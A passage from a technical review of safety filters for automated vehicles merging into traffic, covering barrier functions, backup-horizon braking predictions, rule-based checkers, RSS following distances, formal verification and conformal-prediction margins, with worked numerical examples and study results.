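Reachable sets grow quickly if they allow for everything a car's engine and brakes can do. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that makes them smaller by learning how each driver behaves. The program records the driver's lengthwise and sideways accelerations and finds the smallest ellipse that contains them all. It then assumes that the driver's future accelerations will stay inside the ellipse. If one falls outside, the program enlarges the ellipse.

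If a driver has never accelerated at more than 0.5 m/s², the program doesn't need to allow for 2 m/s², so after four seconds the front edge of the set is 12 m further back. But a driver's calm behaviour on an open road is poor evidence of how they will react when somebody pulls in front of them. The ellipse grows only after the driver has done something new, which may be too late in a merge.

Yang and colleagues say that the initial data must include the worst-case accelerations for the method to remain compatible with a worst-case analysis. However, their ellipse only grows, so one that starts with the worst case will never become smaller than it. The method can therefore provide either the full guarantee or the smaller sets, but not both.

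### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function, written *B* here, measures how much safety margin is left. It might be the distance to the nearest car minus the smallest distance allowed. The checker accepts an action only if

*B*(next) ≥ (1 − λ) *B*(now),

where λ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that sets how much of the margin the car may use up in one step. With λ = 0.2, a margin of 10 m may fall to 8 m in the next step, then to 6.4 m, and so on. It can approach zero but never drop below it. If the policy's action would use up too much, an optimizer finds the closest action that doesn't.

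The condition can keep the car safe only if an action that satisfies it is available. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary car 10 m ahead, and its brakes can slow it by at most 4 m/s². It needs 10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 m to stop, so it will crash. But the margin is still 10 m, and with λ = 0.2 the condition allows the car to use up 2 m of it in the next tenth of a second. The car will cover only 1 m in that time, so the checker would let it continue without braking. The condition first requires the car to slow down when 5 m are left, and stopping in that distance would take a deceleration of 10 m/s².

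A smaller λ makes the car brake earlier. At 10 m/s, λ has to be about 0.04 or less to keep the required braking within 4 m/s², and the car then starts to slow down 25 m away. At 28 m/s, λ has to be about 0.014 or less, and braking starts 196 m away. Both distances are twice the car's stopping distance. A designer can therefore choose a λ that keeps braking within the limit up to a given top speed, but the car will then leave gaps so large that merging in traffic is nearly impossible.

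Another remedy is to take account of how fast the margin is shrinking. Deshpande and Jankovic (2025), in *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, do this for a highway merge in which all the vehicles broadcast their positions and speeds ten times a second. They treat each vehicle as a disc, and define the margin *h* as the squared distance between the centres of two discs minus the square of the smallest distance allowed. The condition is

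*ḧ* + (λ₁ + λ₂) *ḣ* + λ₁λ₂ *h* ≥ 0,

where *ḣ* is the rate at which the margin changes and *ḧ* is the rate at which *ḣ* changes. A margin that is shrinking quickly makes the middle term strongly negative, so the vehicles have to start braking while *h* is still large.

Each vehicle works out what all the vehicles should do, carries out its own part, and corrects its expectations when the others do something different. In one simulation, two vehicles on the highway and two on the ramp approached the merge point at 20 m/s, each highway vehicle nearly tied with one on the ramp. They merged in alternating order with no fixed priority, and none slowed below 5 m/s.

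Deshpande and Jankovic used λ₁ = 0.6 and λ₂ = 2, and tuned their controller to keep braking well below the limit of 6 m/s². This tuning is sensible, but it doesn't prove that enough braking will always be available. With the same two constants and plain distance as the margin, a car approaching a stationary one at 10 m/s would start to brake 22 m away and need at most 3.6 m/s². At 20 m/s both numbers double, and the required 7.2 m/s² exceeds the limit.

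Barrier functions can also account for uncertainty about other drivers. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions for Ramp Merging*, Udatha, Lyu and Dolan (2022) trained a merging policy under a safety condition that only has to hold with a chosen probability. They assume that the random part of each vehicle's motion follows a bell curve with a known average and spread. If the chosen probability were 99%, the errors were independent and the policy made ten decisions a second, the condition would fail at least once in about a third of four-second merges. A failure doesn't always lead to a collision, but a driver who decides to close the gap doesn't produce small, independent errors. Udatha and colleagues also acknowledge that there may not always be an action that meets the condition.

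### Measuring the margin until everyone has stopped

Xu and colleagues solve the braking problem with a backup-horizon method, which predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked as hard as it could, while steering along its route, until all of them had stopped. *B* becomes the smallest margin at any point in this prediction. The condition is still *B*(next) ≥ (1 − λ) *B*(now).

In the example with the stationary car, the method predicts that the moving car will travel 12.5 m, but only 10 m are available. *B* is therefore −2.5 m, and the method correctly treats a collision as unavoidable. With 20 m available, *B* is 7.5 m. If λ is 0.5, the car can hold its speed until *B* is about 2 m, at 14.5 m from the stationary car, and then has to start slowing down.

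The method works because the car can always brake fully, as the prediction assumed. If it does, it follows the predicted path and *B* doesn't fall, so full braking always meets the condition. Any milder action that meets the condition leads to another situation from which full braking would be safe. The car therefore always has a permitted action, which makes the method recursively feasible.

The prediction ends when the last vehicle has stopped, so no one has to set its length in advance. At 50 km/h, with braking of 6 m/s² and a step of 0.1 seconds, it covers 26 steps. At 28 m/s (about 100 km/h), it would cover 49, or nearly five seconds. The calculation stays short because the program chooses only the present action and the braking that follows is fixed.

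When two vehicles approach each other, both reduce the margin. Xu and colleagues give each vehicle a share of the permitted decrease, and the vehicle that has the other ahead of it gets the larger share. In the ramp example, with cars 4.6 m long and a 30 m gap, the follower would get about 89%. Each vehicle can then check its own action without knowing what the other will do. The shares affect how freely each vehicle can move, but the safety proof holds for any shares that add up to one.

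The optimizer that picks the action uses approximations and can be wrong, so a separate program checks the action against the exact conditions. If the action fails, the optimizer tries to correct it up to three times. If it still fails, the vehicle brakes.

The method can accept shorter gaps than RSS because it assumes much more about the other vehicles, which must all cooperate, broadcast without delay and run the same method. If the ego vehicle and a follower are both travelling at 28 m/s, 14 m apart, and both brake at 6 m/s² at the same moment, they stop 14 m apart. The margin is positive, although the minimum gap under RSS is 32.8 m even with an alert driver. But if the follower has a human driver who takes half a second to respond, it travels 14 m before braking, which uses up the whole margin.

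The proof also covers only the moments when the controller makes a decision, every tenth of a second, and assumes that the vehicles move exactly as a simplified model predicts. A real car would need some extra distance to allow for movement between decisions and for errors in the model.

### Barrier functions learned from data

Designing a barrier function by hand is difficult because it has to account for the vehicle's limits in every situation, so researchers have trained neural networks to learn barrier functions instead. Xu and colleagues cite learned barrier functions that can coordinate more than a thousand agents, but whose safety nobody has verified. In earlier work, they trained a network to estimate the distance between two rectangular vehicles.

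A learned function is at first only a *candidate*. To become a valid barrier function, it has to meet three requirements:

- It is negative in every unsafe situation, such as when two cars overlap.
- It is zero or positive in the situations from which the car will start.
- Wherever it is zero or positive, the car has an action within its physical limits that satisfies *B*(next) ≥ (1 − λ) *B*(now).

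The plain distance to a stationary car failed the third requirement. Training can encourage a network to meet this requirement by penalizing violations in a large sample of situations, but the guarantee holds only if the network meets it in every situation. If a developer tests 10 million random situations and finds no violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is still about 3 in 10 million. At ten decisions a second, that rate would mean about one violation every 90 hours of driving.

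The real rate could be higher, because the situations a car encounters are not a random sample. A policy trained to merge quickly will use whatever margin the barrier function allows, so the car will spend much of its time near the edge of what the network classifies as safe. If the network slightly overestimates safety somewhere along that edge, the policy may well steer the car there repeatedly.

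There are too many possible situations to check one by one. Xu and colleagues describe each vehicle with five numbers, so a pair needs ten, and a grid with 100 values for each number would have 10²⁰ points. A proof therefore has to cover whole regions at once, as the tools for verifying neural networks do. It also has to use the right physical limits. A function that is valid for a vehicle capable of braking at 6 m/s² may not be valid on a wet road where it can only brake at 4 m/s².

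Even so, a learned barrier function is a much better candidate for verification than a learned driver. Its input is a few positions and speeds rather than a camera image, and engineers can write down exactly what it has to do. A proof about the barrier function also stays valid when they retrain the driving policy.

A developer who can't complete the proof could still use the network to suggest actions and leave the decision to an exact test like the one in the backup-horizon method. An error in the network would then cause some unnecessary braking, but it couldn't make an unsafe action pass the test.

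## How many collisions does checking prevent, and what does it cost?

The fairest way to measure a check's effect is to run the same controller with and without it. In simulation, checks often prevent nine out of ten collisions, and some checks backed by a proof have prevented all of them when traffic behaved as the proof assumes. The drawbacks are harder to quantify because fewer studies measure them and they take several forms, including slower merges, harder braking and safe manoeuvres that the check blocks.

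### From SafetyNet to proofs

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) at Toyota's Woven Planet made an early comparison in *SafetyNet*. They trained a planner by imitation on 300 hours of city driving and added a layer of hand-written rules. The layer rejects any trajectory that the car could not physically follow, that breaks a traffic rule, or that comes too close to the forecast positions of other road users. It replaces a rejected trajectory with the most similar one from a set of simple alternatives that pass the same tests.

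| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | Planner with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Harsh braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the human driver's progress | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The rules cut collisions by 95%. They also removed most of the harsh braking, presumably because they reject trajectories with sudden changes in acceleration. But the car was overly passive about 30% more often.

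More training data slowly reduced the unchecked planner's collisions, while the rules kept collisions near zero even for planners trained on less than 50 hours. This favours checking, but 300 hours of data is very little next to the 9,500 years of self-play used to train Apple's controller, so the result shows only that a check is a quick way to make a lightly trained planner safer.

Vitelli and colleagues also drove the system for just over 150 miles in San Francisco with a safety driver, and the rules were in control about 7.9% of the time. At the simulated rate, a car would have less than one collision in that distance, so the road test is better evidence of how often the rules take control than of how many crashes they prevent.

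SafetyNet's rules don't prove that a trajectory is safe, because they test it against forecasts. In one simulated failure, the car was already close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback left too little room. Over-optimistic forecasts also explain why three of the planners that Mustafa and colleagues tested kept colliding, even though they measured risk the same way as the one that never collided.

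More recent checks differ in how they set the limit. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives the car a risk budget for the whole drive and defines risk as closeness to other vehicles. The check divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left and rejects any action that would use more than that share. It tightens the limit further in dense or fast-changing traffic.

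With the same trained policy, this check lowered the average collision rate in merges from 0.112 to 0.012. But in the setting where traffic varied most, the rate fell only from 0.025 to 0.020, much less than the spread between runs. Tomashevskiy did not measure delay. The guarantee also assumes that an acceptable alternative action always exists.

### Ten unsafe policies and eleven filters

Xu and colleagues ran a harder test with ten policies from an early stage of training, when the policies were fast and collided 2.2 to 2.8 times per kilometre. The policies still collided 1.39 times per kilometre without the random variation that training adds to their actions. Each policy then drove on the roundabout and the intersection with each of eleven safety filters, in 60 one-minute runs per filter.

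Some of the filters look one step ahead, like the simple barrier condition that let a car approach a stationary one until it was too late to brake. Others predict what would happen if the vehicles braked to a stop. A run lost its guarantee if, at any moment, full braking would no longer have kept every vehicle within its safety margins. These are the results for six of the filters:

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Vehicles finishing per second |
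|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One step ahead, worst rival | 1.22 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.75 |
| One step ahead, exact vehicle shapes | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
| One step ahead, best rival | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Braking prediction of fixed length | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Accept the action or brake fully | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Xu and colleagues' backup-horizon filter | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

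Every filter that checked one step ahead failed to prevent some collisions, and each of those collisions followed a moment when no available action met the filter's condition. Vehicles still collided under a one-step filter that used their exact shapes, while a version of the backup-horizon filter prevented all collisions even with rounded, slightly oversized shapes. The worst of the competing filters slowed traffic down and prevented hardly any collisions.

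The filter that either accepts an action or brakes fully was just as safe as the backup-horizon filter, but much rougher. It fell back to full braking 65.7 times per 1,000 steps, or about once every 1.5 seconds per vehicle at ten steps a second. The backup-horizon filter, which moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, did so about once every 30 seconds. Nearly as many vehicles finished either way, so the difference would not be clear from throughput alone.

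Throughput rose with all the collision-free filters, but this doesn't show that safety has no effect on traffic flow. The simulator gives any vehicle that collides a new route, so fewer collisions automatically mean that more vehicles finish. Making the filter stricter, so that it allowed only a tenth of the safety margin to disappear per step instead of half, reduced throughput from 1.20 to 1.02 vehicles per second.

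Zero collisions in 60 runs is good evidence that the program does what the proof describes, but very little evidence about real cars. The runs total 14 hours of driving, or at most 700 km at the 50 km/h speed limit, which is too little to rule out a collision every 230 km or so. The simulator also moved the vehicles with the same simplified equations as the proof.

### A roundabout without its human drivers

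The same team then compared filtered policies with people, using drone recordings of the roundabout. They chose stretches with only cars and vans and replaced all 1,264 vehicles with ones controlled by a filtered policy. Each entered at the recorded time and speed and followed the recorded route. In 115 km of driving, none collided or touched the edge of its lane.

The median journey took 10.3 seconds under the policies, 14% less than the 12.0 seconds human drivers took. The policies saved about 90% of that time before joining the ring. At the entry, 2.0% of policy-driven vehicles stopped, compared with 13.8% of human-driven ones.

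The policies saved that time by taking gaps that people leave. Xu and colleagues measured the gap when each entering vehicle was 11.3 m from the merge point. People had an even chance of going first when the next car on the ring was 3.89 seconds from that point, compared with 1.39 seconds for the policies. A car entering at 10 m/s takes 1.13 seconds to cover 11.3 m, so with a 1.39-second gap it would arrive only about a quarter of a second before a car on the ring that held its speed. The car on the ring will usually have to brake, and in one example it slowed from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s.

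This worked because all the vehicles cooperated, as the filter requires. The filter ignores right of way, but a human on the ring has it and may not expect to brake. At 8.8 m/s, a car 1.39 seconds away has 12 m to go, and it covers nearly 9 m of that if the driver takes a second to react. The 14% better reflects what full cooperation could save than what one checked car would save among human drivers.

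The ride was also less comfortable. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was about four times as high as for the human drivers. Neither the filter nor the reward penalized jerk, so some of this discomfort may be fairly easy to remove.

### Delay and braking in merges

In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured safety and delay for a single car merging among drivers who don't share its software, on a simulated ramp with a 70 m merging area. Their check predicts the car's path under the proposed action and the other cars' paths at constant speed. If the paths come too close, it slows the car down instead.

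They trained one policy with the check and one without, then tested each in 400 merges at three traffic densities. In dense traffic, the average merge took 12.33 seconds with the check and 12.08 without. At the lower densities the difference was 0.04 seconds or less. With the check, a score for risky situations fell from 0.23 to 0.02 in dense traffic, and the share of successful merges rose from 97.2% to 98.3%.

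The delay was tiny, but collisions did not go down. The reported rates imply about eight collisions in 1,200 merges with the check and about five without, too few to say that either is safer. One likely reason is that the check assumes constant speeds, so it doesn't account for a driver who closes the gap. It also never tests whether slowing down is safe. A change to the learning method later cut the time in dense traffic to 11.87 seconds with the check still on, which suggests that training can make up for a delay this small.

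*High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning* (Kamran, Ren and Lauer, 2021) uses a stricter check. The ego vehicle could enter a merging area only if it could leave half a second before the next car arrived, even if that car accelerated at 4 m/s² up to 15 m/s. It also had to be able to stop if the car ahead braked to a standstill. Otherwise, it planned to stop before the merging area. None of the paper's controllers collided, so they differed only in speed and comfort.

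These are the results in fast traffic where 70% of drivers were willing to yield. The discomfort score averages the square of any jerk above 5 m/s³.

| How the car approaches while it may not yet enter | Average time | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going and brakes late | 9.5 s | 28.9 |
| Slows down early | 11.7 s | 3.7 |
| Avoids all sudden changes | 11.7 s | 2.2 |
| Learned choice between approaches | 9.7 s | 1.1 |

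The car that braked late was fast because it was often still moving when a gap opened, but it had to brake sharply whenever no gap did. The learned controller was almost as fast and far smoother. It used the last 2.4 seconds of the other cars' movements, which apparently helped it identify which drivers were slowing down for it. When only 30% of drivers would yield, it took 13.2 seconds, so even with a worst-case check, its speed still depends on other drivers. Combining the learned controller with the check is still a good design, because a wrong prediction can make the car slower or the ride less comfortable but can't cause a collision if the check's assumptions hold.

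A check can even help a car complete its merges. In tests reported in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a policy trained without a check completed 59.3% of merges, while one that took its best-rated action among those that kept a safe distance completed 87.0%. The unchecked policy had crashed in nearly every training run, so it may have had little chance to learn how to complete a merge.

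But the benefit of a check depends on what replaces the policy's action. When a rule-based driver took over in dangerous situations, only 48.2% of runs were free of collisions, compared with 97.3% for the policy with no check. The rule-based driver used the Intelligent Driver Model, which is designed for following a car in a lane, and that may explain why it performed so poorly in a merge. Yan and colleagues trained each system separately and limited the ego vehicle to 10 m/s, so these figures are a rough guide to what a check adds.

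### Vetoes that people would have resolved

If a car's manoeuvres are falsely vetoed at every gap, it may never leave the ramp. Wang (2026), in *CARVE*, studied false vetoes in recordings of merges, roundabouts and intersections without signals. In all 589 cases, a rule about gaps or timing rejected the ego vehicle's manoeuvre, but the people in the recordings resolved the situation.

CARVE looks for a small change that would make the rejected manoeuvre acceptable. The ego vehicle might wait a moment, or another driver might slow down a little. The program works in five steps:

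1. It finds the most important rule that the manoeuvre breaks, and by how much.
2. It lists the changes that would help, such as the ego vehicle waiting or a particular driver slowing by a certain amount.
3. It adds changes one at a time, preferring those that gain the most margin for the least effort.
4. It checks the altered manoeuvre against all the rules and limits again.
5. It looks for a fallback that the ego vehicle could carry out alone.

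The resulting certificate names the broken rule, the changes, who has to make each one, and the fallback if there is one. For another driver *j*, the largest reduction in speed that the certificate may request is

*B*<sub>j</sub> = β × min(*a*<sub>j</sub>*T*, *v*<sub>j</sub>),

where *v*<sub>j</sub> is the driver's speed, *a*<sub>j</sub> is how hard the driver can brake, and *T* is 5 seconds. The factor β depends on right of way. It is 0.8 for a driver who should give way, 0.5 if neither has priority, and 0 for a driver who has priority.

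For a driver travelling at 10 m/s who can brake at 2 m/s², the limits are 8, 5 and 0 m/s. The 8 m/s limit is loose, since slowing from 10 to 2 m/s is nearly a stop, although the search favours smaller requests. The zero limit is stricter. On a ramp where joining traffic has to give way, it would prevent CARVE from requesting any braking from the follower on the highway, even the gentle 1 m/s² that made the merge comfortable in the ramp example. CARVE is more useful where neither driver has priority, or where the other driver should give way.

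The program rescued 211 of the 589 manoeuvres (35.8%) with changes to the ego vehicle alone, and 581 (98.6%) with requests to other drivers as well. When Wang removed the right-of-way factor, it rescued all 589, but 14 certificates then included a request for a driver with priority to give way. The program also rejected all 400 cases that Wang had designed to be beyond repair.

The certificate shows that a request to another driver is reasonable under the stated rules, but not that the driver will comply. This limitation affects 574 of the 581 rescues, all of which included a request. In 204 of those, the ego vehicle could have solved the problem alone, so the program sometimes relies on other drivers unnecessarily. In the other 370, the program found no fallback that the ego vehicle could carry out alone, so these are the manoeuvres that were added by allowing requests.

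For those 370, the certificate is therefore not enough for the car to commit before the other driver has slowed. Wang similarly writes that the car must keep monitoring and repeating the certification. CARVE could then help a planner decide which gaps to pursue, while a separate check determines when to enter.

Replaying recordings also can't show whether drivers would slow for an automated car. The recorded drivers slowed for a person who moved in a particular way, and they might not slow for a car that moves differently. Where Wang could measure the slowing, about a third of the drivers had slowed by more than the program's limit, so a request within that limit might not always have been enough. Because every case had ended well, we can't use the study to estimate how often a veto is false in ordinary traffic or how often a driver would ignore the request.

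The right-of-way labels are uncertain too. Only one of the 589 cases had complete official information about who had priority, and in 402 the program inferred it from the road layout and the vehicles' arrival. If that inference is wrong, the certificate may require the wrong driver to yield.

### Training with the filter on

A controller that always drives with a filter may not learn to stop proposing unsafe actions. In the earlier ramp example, the filter reduced an acceleration of 2 m/s² to about 1.5. A policy that proposed 3 m/s² would have produced the same movement and earned the same reward, so training would not favor either proposal. Xu and colleagues therefore subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to how much the filter changes the car's next speed and steering.

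Training each of the ten unsafe policies on both maps with the backup-horizon filter on caused no collisions in any of the 20 runs, while ordinary training caused 2.29 collisions per kilometre. After training, the filter changed 6.1% of the policies' actions, down from 13.7%, and fallbacks fell from 3.1 to 0.23 per 1,000 vehicle-steps.

The team switched the filter off to test whether the policies had come to depend on it. Collisions without the filter had fallen from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre, and more vehicles were reaching their exits than before, so the policies had not simply learned to stop. Training with the cruder filter that brakes fully gave the same 0.04. This is fairly strong evidence against dependence, but every filtered run included the penalty, so it doesn't show whether policies trained without a penalty would depend on the filter.

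Other studies also found that a policy can adapt to its filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports faster learning and less "chattering", in which the controller repeatedly pushes towards a limit and the filter pushes it back. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), which trains a car to drift, the filter made large corrections at first and smaller ones as the policy improved. Even with those corrections, the car strayed so far from its path in early training that runs ended prematurely.

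*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter need not hold learning back, because training with one can still reach the best policy that respects the safety constraint. But if the constraint rules out most safe merges, even that policy will be slow.

A policy can need a filter to perform well even if it doesn't need the filter to stay safe. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots trained for a competitive game and calls it critical to use the same filter in training and afterwards, because the policy learns which moves the filter won't override. If a company replaced its filter, its cars might hesitate or brake more until it retrained them.

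The filter also has to stay on after training. A rate of 0.04 collisions per kilometre is one every 25 km, which is too high for any car on the road, even though the count includes touching the edge of a lane.

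## When can a certified action still end in a collision?

The filters that prevented every collision ran in simulators where the filters' assumptions were true. On a real road, an action can pass its check and still end in a crash if one of those assumptions is false. In a merge, the assumptions concern where the other vehicles are, what their drivers may do, how well the tyres grip and how quickly information arrives.

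### Vehicles in the wrong place

A certified action can end in a collision most simply when the perception software misses a vehicle, because any checker that relies on that software will miss it too. An RSS system uses the car's full perception software to locate other vehicles, so Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone could verify one from end to end.

Smaller sensor errors can also make the checker approve an unsafe gap. In the ramp example, suppose the sensors measure the follower's speed as 26 m/s when it is really 28. The calculated minimum gap for an alert driver is then 22.6 m instead of 32.8 m, so the checker could approve a gap about 10 m too short. Engineers can add an allowance for such errors, and Yang and colleagues assume that sensor errors stay within a known limit. But Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that any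 series of readings has some chance, however small, of being badly wrong.

Orzechowski and colleagues represent hidden traffic with imaginary vehicles that travel at no more than 110% of the speed limit. In four seconds, a motorcycle doing 40 m/s (144 km/h) would get about 38 m further than these vehicles could. The researchers accept the risk because the speeding rider would be to blame. Their method also depends on a correct map and on knowing which areas are hidden. If the software wrongly classifies a stretch of lane behind a truck as visible, it won't place an imaginary vehicle there.

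Vehicles that broadcast their movements avoid some of these problems, but the messages must arrive on time. The two cooperating cars that braked from 28 m/s had 14 m between them. At ten messages a second, losing three in a row would add a delay of 0.3 s, in which the following car would travel 8.4 m, more than half the gap. Koopman and colleagues suggest treating such messages as evidence about current conditions, not as facts.

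### Drivers and roads outside the limits

A merging car has to keep a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind. Calculating the safe distance to the car ahead requires assuming a limit on how hard that car can brake, and nobody knows the true limit. It depends on the brakes, the tyres and even the strength of the driver's leg, and a car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes could stop it.

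Koopman and colleagues calculated the RSS following distance for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second. In the last column, the stopping distance of the car ahead is zero.

| Ego vehicle can brake at | Car ahead brakes at up to 5.9 m/s² | Car ahead brakes at up to 9.8 m/s² | Car ahead stops dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 m/s² | 19 m | 41 m | 72 m |
| 2.9 m/s² | 79 m | 100 m | 132 m |
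| 0.5 m/s² (ice) | 674 m | 695 m | 727 m |

A checker set for good grip might accept a gap of 41 m. If the road is slippery enough to halve the ego vehicle's braking, that gap is about 60 m too short. A checker always set for ice would be safe in this respect, but it would require a gap of nearly 700 m even on a dry road.

It isn't always cautious to assume poor grip. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a trained model that estimates the grip of the car ahead. The dangerous error is to underestimate it, because that car can then stop sooner than the checker predicts. Grip can also differ between two cars on the same road. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car braking on a cleared tyre track while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice.

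Ramps often curve, and tyres that are turning a car have less grip left for braking. At 20 m/s on a curve with a radius of 80 m, the car needs 5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If the tyres can supply 8 m/s² in total, about 6.2 m/s² remains for braking. If the ramp is wet and they can supply only 5.5 m/s², about 2.3 m/s² remains, so the car can't carry out a fallback that brakes at 4 m/s².

Koopman and colleagues showed that the original RSS formula can allow a collision unless the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s behind a truck travelling at 20 m/s. Both start braking at the same moment, the ego vehicle at 8 m/s² and the truck at 4 m/s². They need 56.25 m and 50 m to stop, so the formula requires a gap of 6.25 m. But the ego vehicle gains 12.5 m on the truck before their speeds match, so it would hit the truck while both are still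 moving. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for such cases.

### When no safe action is left

The induction argument guarantees a fallback only while other drivers stay within the assumed limits. Suppose the ego vehicle has just merged at 28 m/s when a car doing 20 m/s moves in from the far lane, 5 m ahead. The ego vehicle responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². It closes 1.6 m of the gap before it brakes and would need another 4 m to slow to the other car's speed, so the cars collide. The hard braking also leaves less room for any vehicle behind.

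Stopping can be dangerous even when it goes as planned. Jackson and colleagues call emergency braking on a clear highway plainly unacceptable, and a car that stops gently in a live lane is still an obstacle. A driver who approaches at 28 m/s, takes a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 126 m to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until it is 100 m away, that driver hits it at about 52 km/h. Pulling onto the shoulder or keeping pace with traffic may be a better fallback, but the checker must then verify that the shoulder or the lane ahead is clear.

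Under RSS, the rear driver would probably be responsible for that crash. This may well be the right verdict, but it doesn't prevent the crash. The RSS guarantee holds only if everyone follows the rules, as its developers acknowledge in *Vision Zero* (2019). *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes it as unrealistic to expect all drivers to follow them at all times, but still finds the rules useful for working out who was responsible.

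A guarantee that a car won't cause accidents is easy to confuse with a guarantee that it won't have any. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post on the forum LessWrong, first stated that cars following RSS among law-abiding drivers would only *have* accidents if their sensors were wrong. A commenter objected that RSS doesn't prove this, and the post was changed to say "cause" instead of "have".

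### A proof about highway driving

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* that a car following certain rules can drive on a highway indefinitely without a collision. They were working on a public challenge and found that its written specification did not match its simulator.

They wrote the proof in differential dynamic logic, which can describe software decisions and continuous motion together, and checked it with a program called KeYmaera X. The model has two cars in one straight lane. The other car may accelerate or brake at any moment, within limits. The ego vehicle makes a decision at least every *T* seconds and can always brake at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder. When it is the car behind, it has to maintain

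*x*<sub>e</sub> + *v*<sub>e</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>min</sub>) + *L* < *x*<sub>o</sub> + *v*<sub>o</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>max</sub>),

where *x* is position, *v* is speed, *L* is the length of a car, and *e* and *o* stand for the ego vehicle and the other car. In words, if both cars braked now, the ego vehicle would still stop behind the other one. Before it accepts an action, the checker also adds the distance the ego vehicle could cover before its next decision. If the condition fails, the car brakes.

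In a second proof, the ego vehicle is in front and its fallback is to accelerate. Each proof involves only one other car, but a merging vehicle usually has one car ahead and another behind, so it might have to brake for one and accelerate for the other.

The first mismatch was in the meaning of "brake". In the specification, braking slows a moving car, but in the simulator's supplied configuration it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A car doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore speed up to 15 m/s when told to brake. Prebet and colleagues changed the setting and trained a new network, but other differences remained. The simulator always gave the ego vehicle full braking power, while the specification allowed for less. The cars ahead also rarely braked hard, so training did little to prepare the network for it.

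When the car ahead made an emergency stop, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. It had no crashes with either a monitor that replaced its unsafe actions or a shield that chose its highest-rated safe action.

A second network, trained with sudden braking, had no crashes in 1,000 such runs. A verification tool still found 11,059 regions of possible inputs in which the network could choose an unsafe action. Simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic. This is strong evidence that verification can find failures that a reasonable test misses.

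In 181 of those starting situations, though, the car crashed even if it braked immediately, which should be safe according to the proof. These crashes disappeared when the simulator used finer time steps. The simulator also sometimes produced speeds outside the model's permitted range.

The proof was correct, but it applied to the cars in the model, which differed slightly from those in the simulator. Prebet and colleagues treated the specification as correct, but acknowledged that in other projects the model might need correcting instead. Real cars and roads will differ from both the model and the simulator, and only measurements can show by how much.

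### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction instead uses the errors of past forecasts to set a safety margin that is guaranteed to be large enough with a chosen probability.

Suppose a planner forecasts the follower's position in 19 recorded merges, and engineers note the largest error in each. The five largest of these are 2.2, 2.5, 2.9, 3.6 and 5.2 m. For a 90% guarantee from *N* recordings, the rule is to sort the errors from smallest to largest and take number

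*k* = (*N* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.

Here *k* is 18, so the margin is 3.6 m. If the next merge is like the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places in the order, and in 18 of them the error is no more than 3.6 m. The rule works however poor the forecasts are, because worse forecasts produce a larger margin.

A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 recordings, and a guarantee of at most one failure in a million merges needs at least 999,999. The guarantee also holds only on average over all merges. If 5% of drivers speed up to close the gap, the planner could meet its 90% target even if the margin were too small for every one of them.

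The recordings also have to be comparable with future driving. Moments from the same drive tend to resemble each other, so *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) counts each drive as one unit. It also requires the planner to select trajectories the same way on the road as it did for the recordings, so a software update could mean collecting new recordings.

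### When the merge changes the errors

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) presents an early planner of this kind, which relies on the assumption that the car's actions don't change how others behave. That may be roughly true of a cautious car among pedestrians, but a car merging in dense traffic often needs to change what the follower does.

Suppose the 19 recordings come from a car that kept far from followers. With its new 3.6 m margin, the car merges closer to them, and the followers react more strongly. If every forecast error grows by half, four of the 19 errors exceed 3.6 m, and the margin is large enough only about 80% of the time. Engineers could collect new recordings and recalculate, but the new margin would again change how the car drives.

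Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, propose adding some margin for each change in the car's driving. They start with a margin large enough to be safe, record errors and then reduce the margin gradually. If *r* is the old margin and *q* is the margin that the new recordings suggest, the next one is

(*q* + κ*r*) / (1 + κ),

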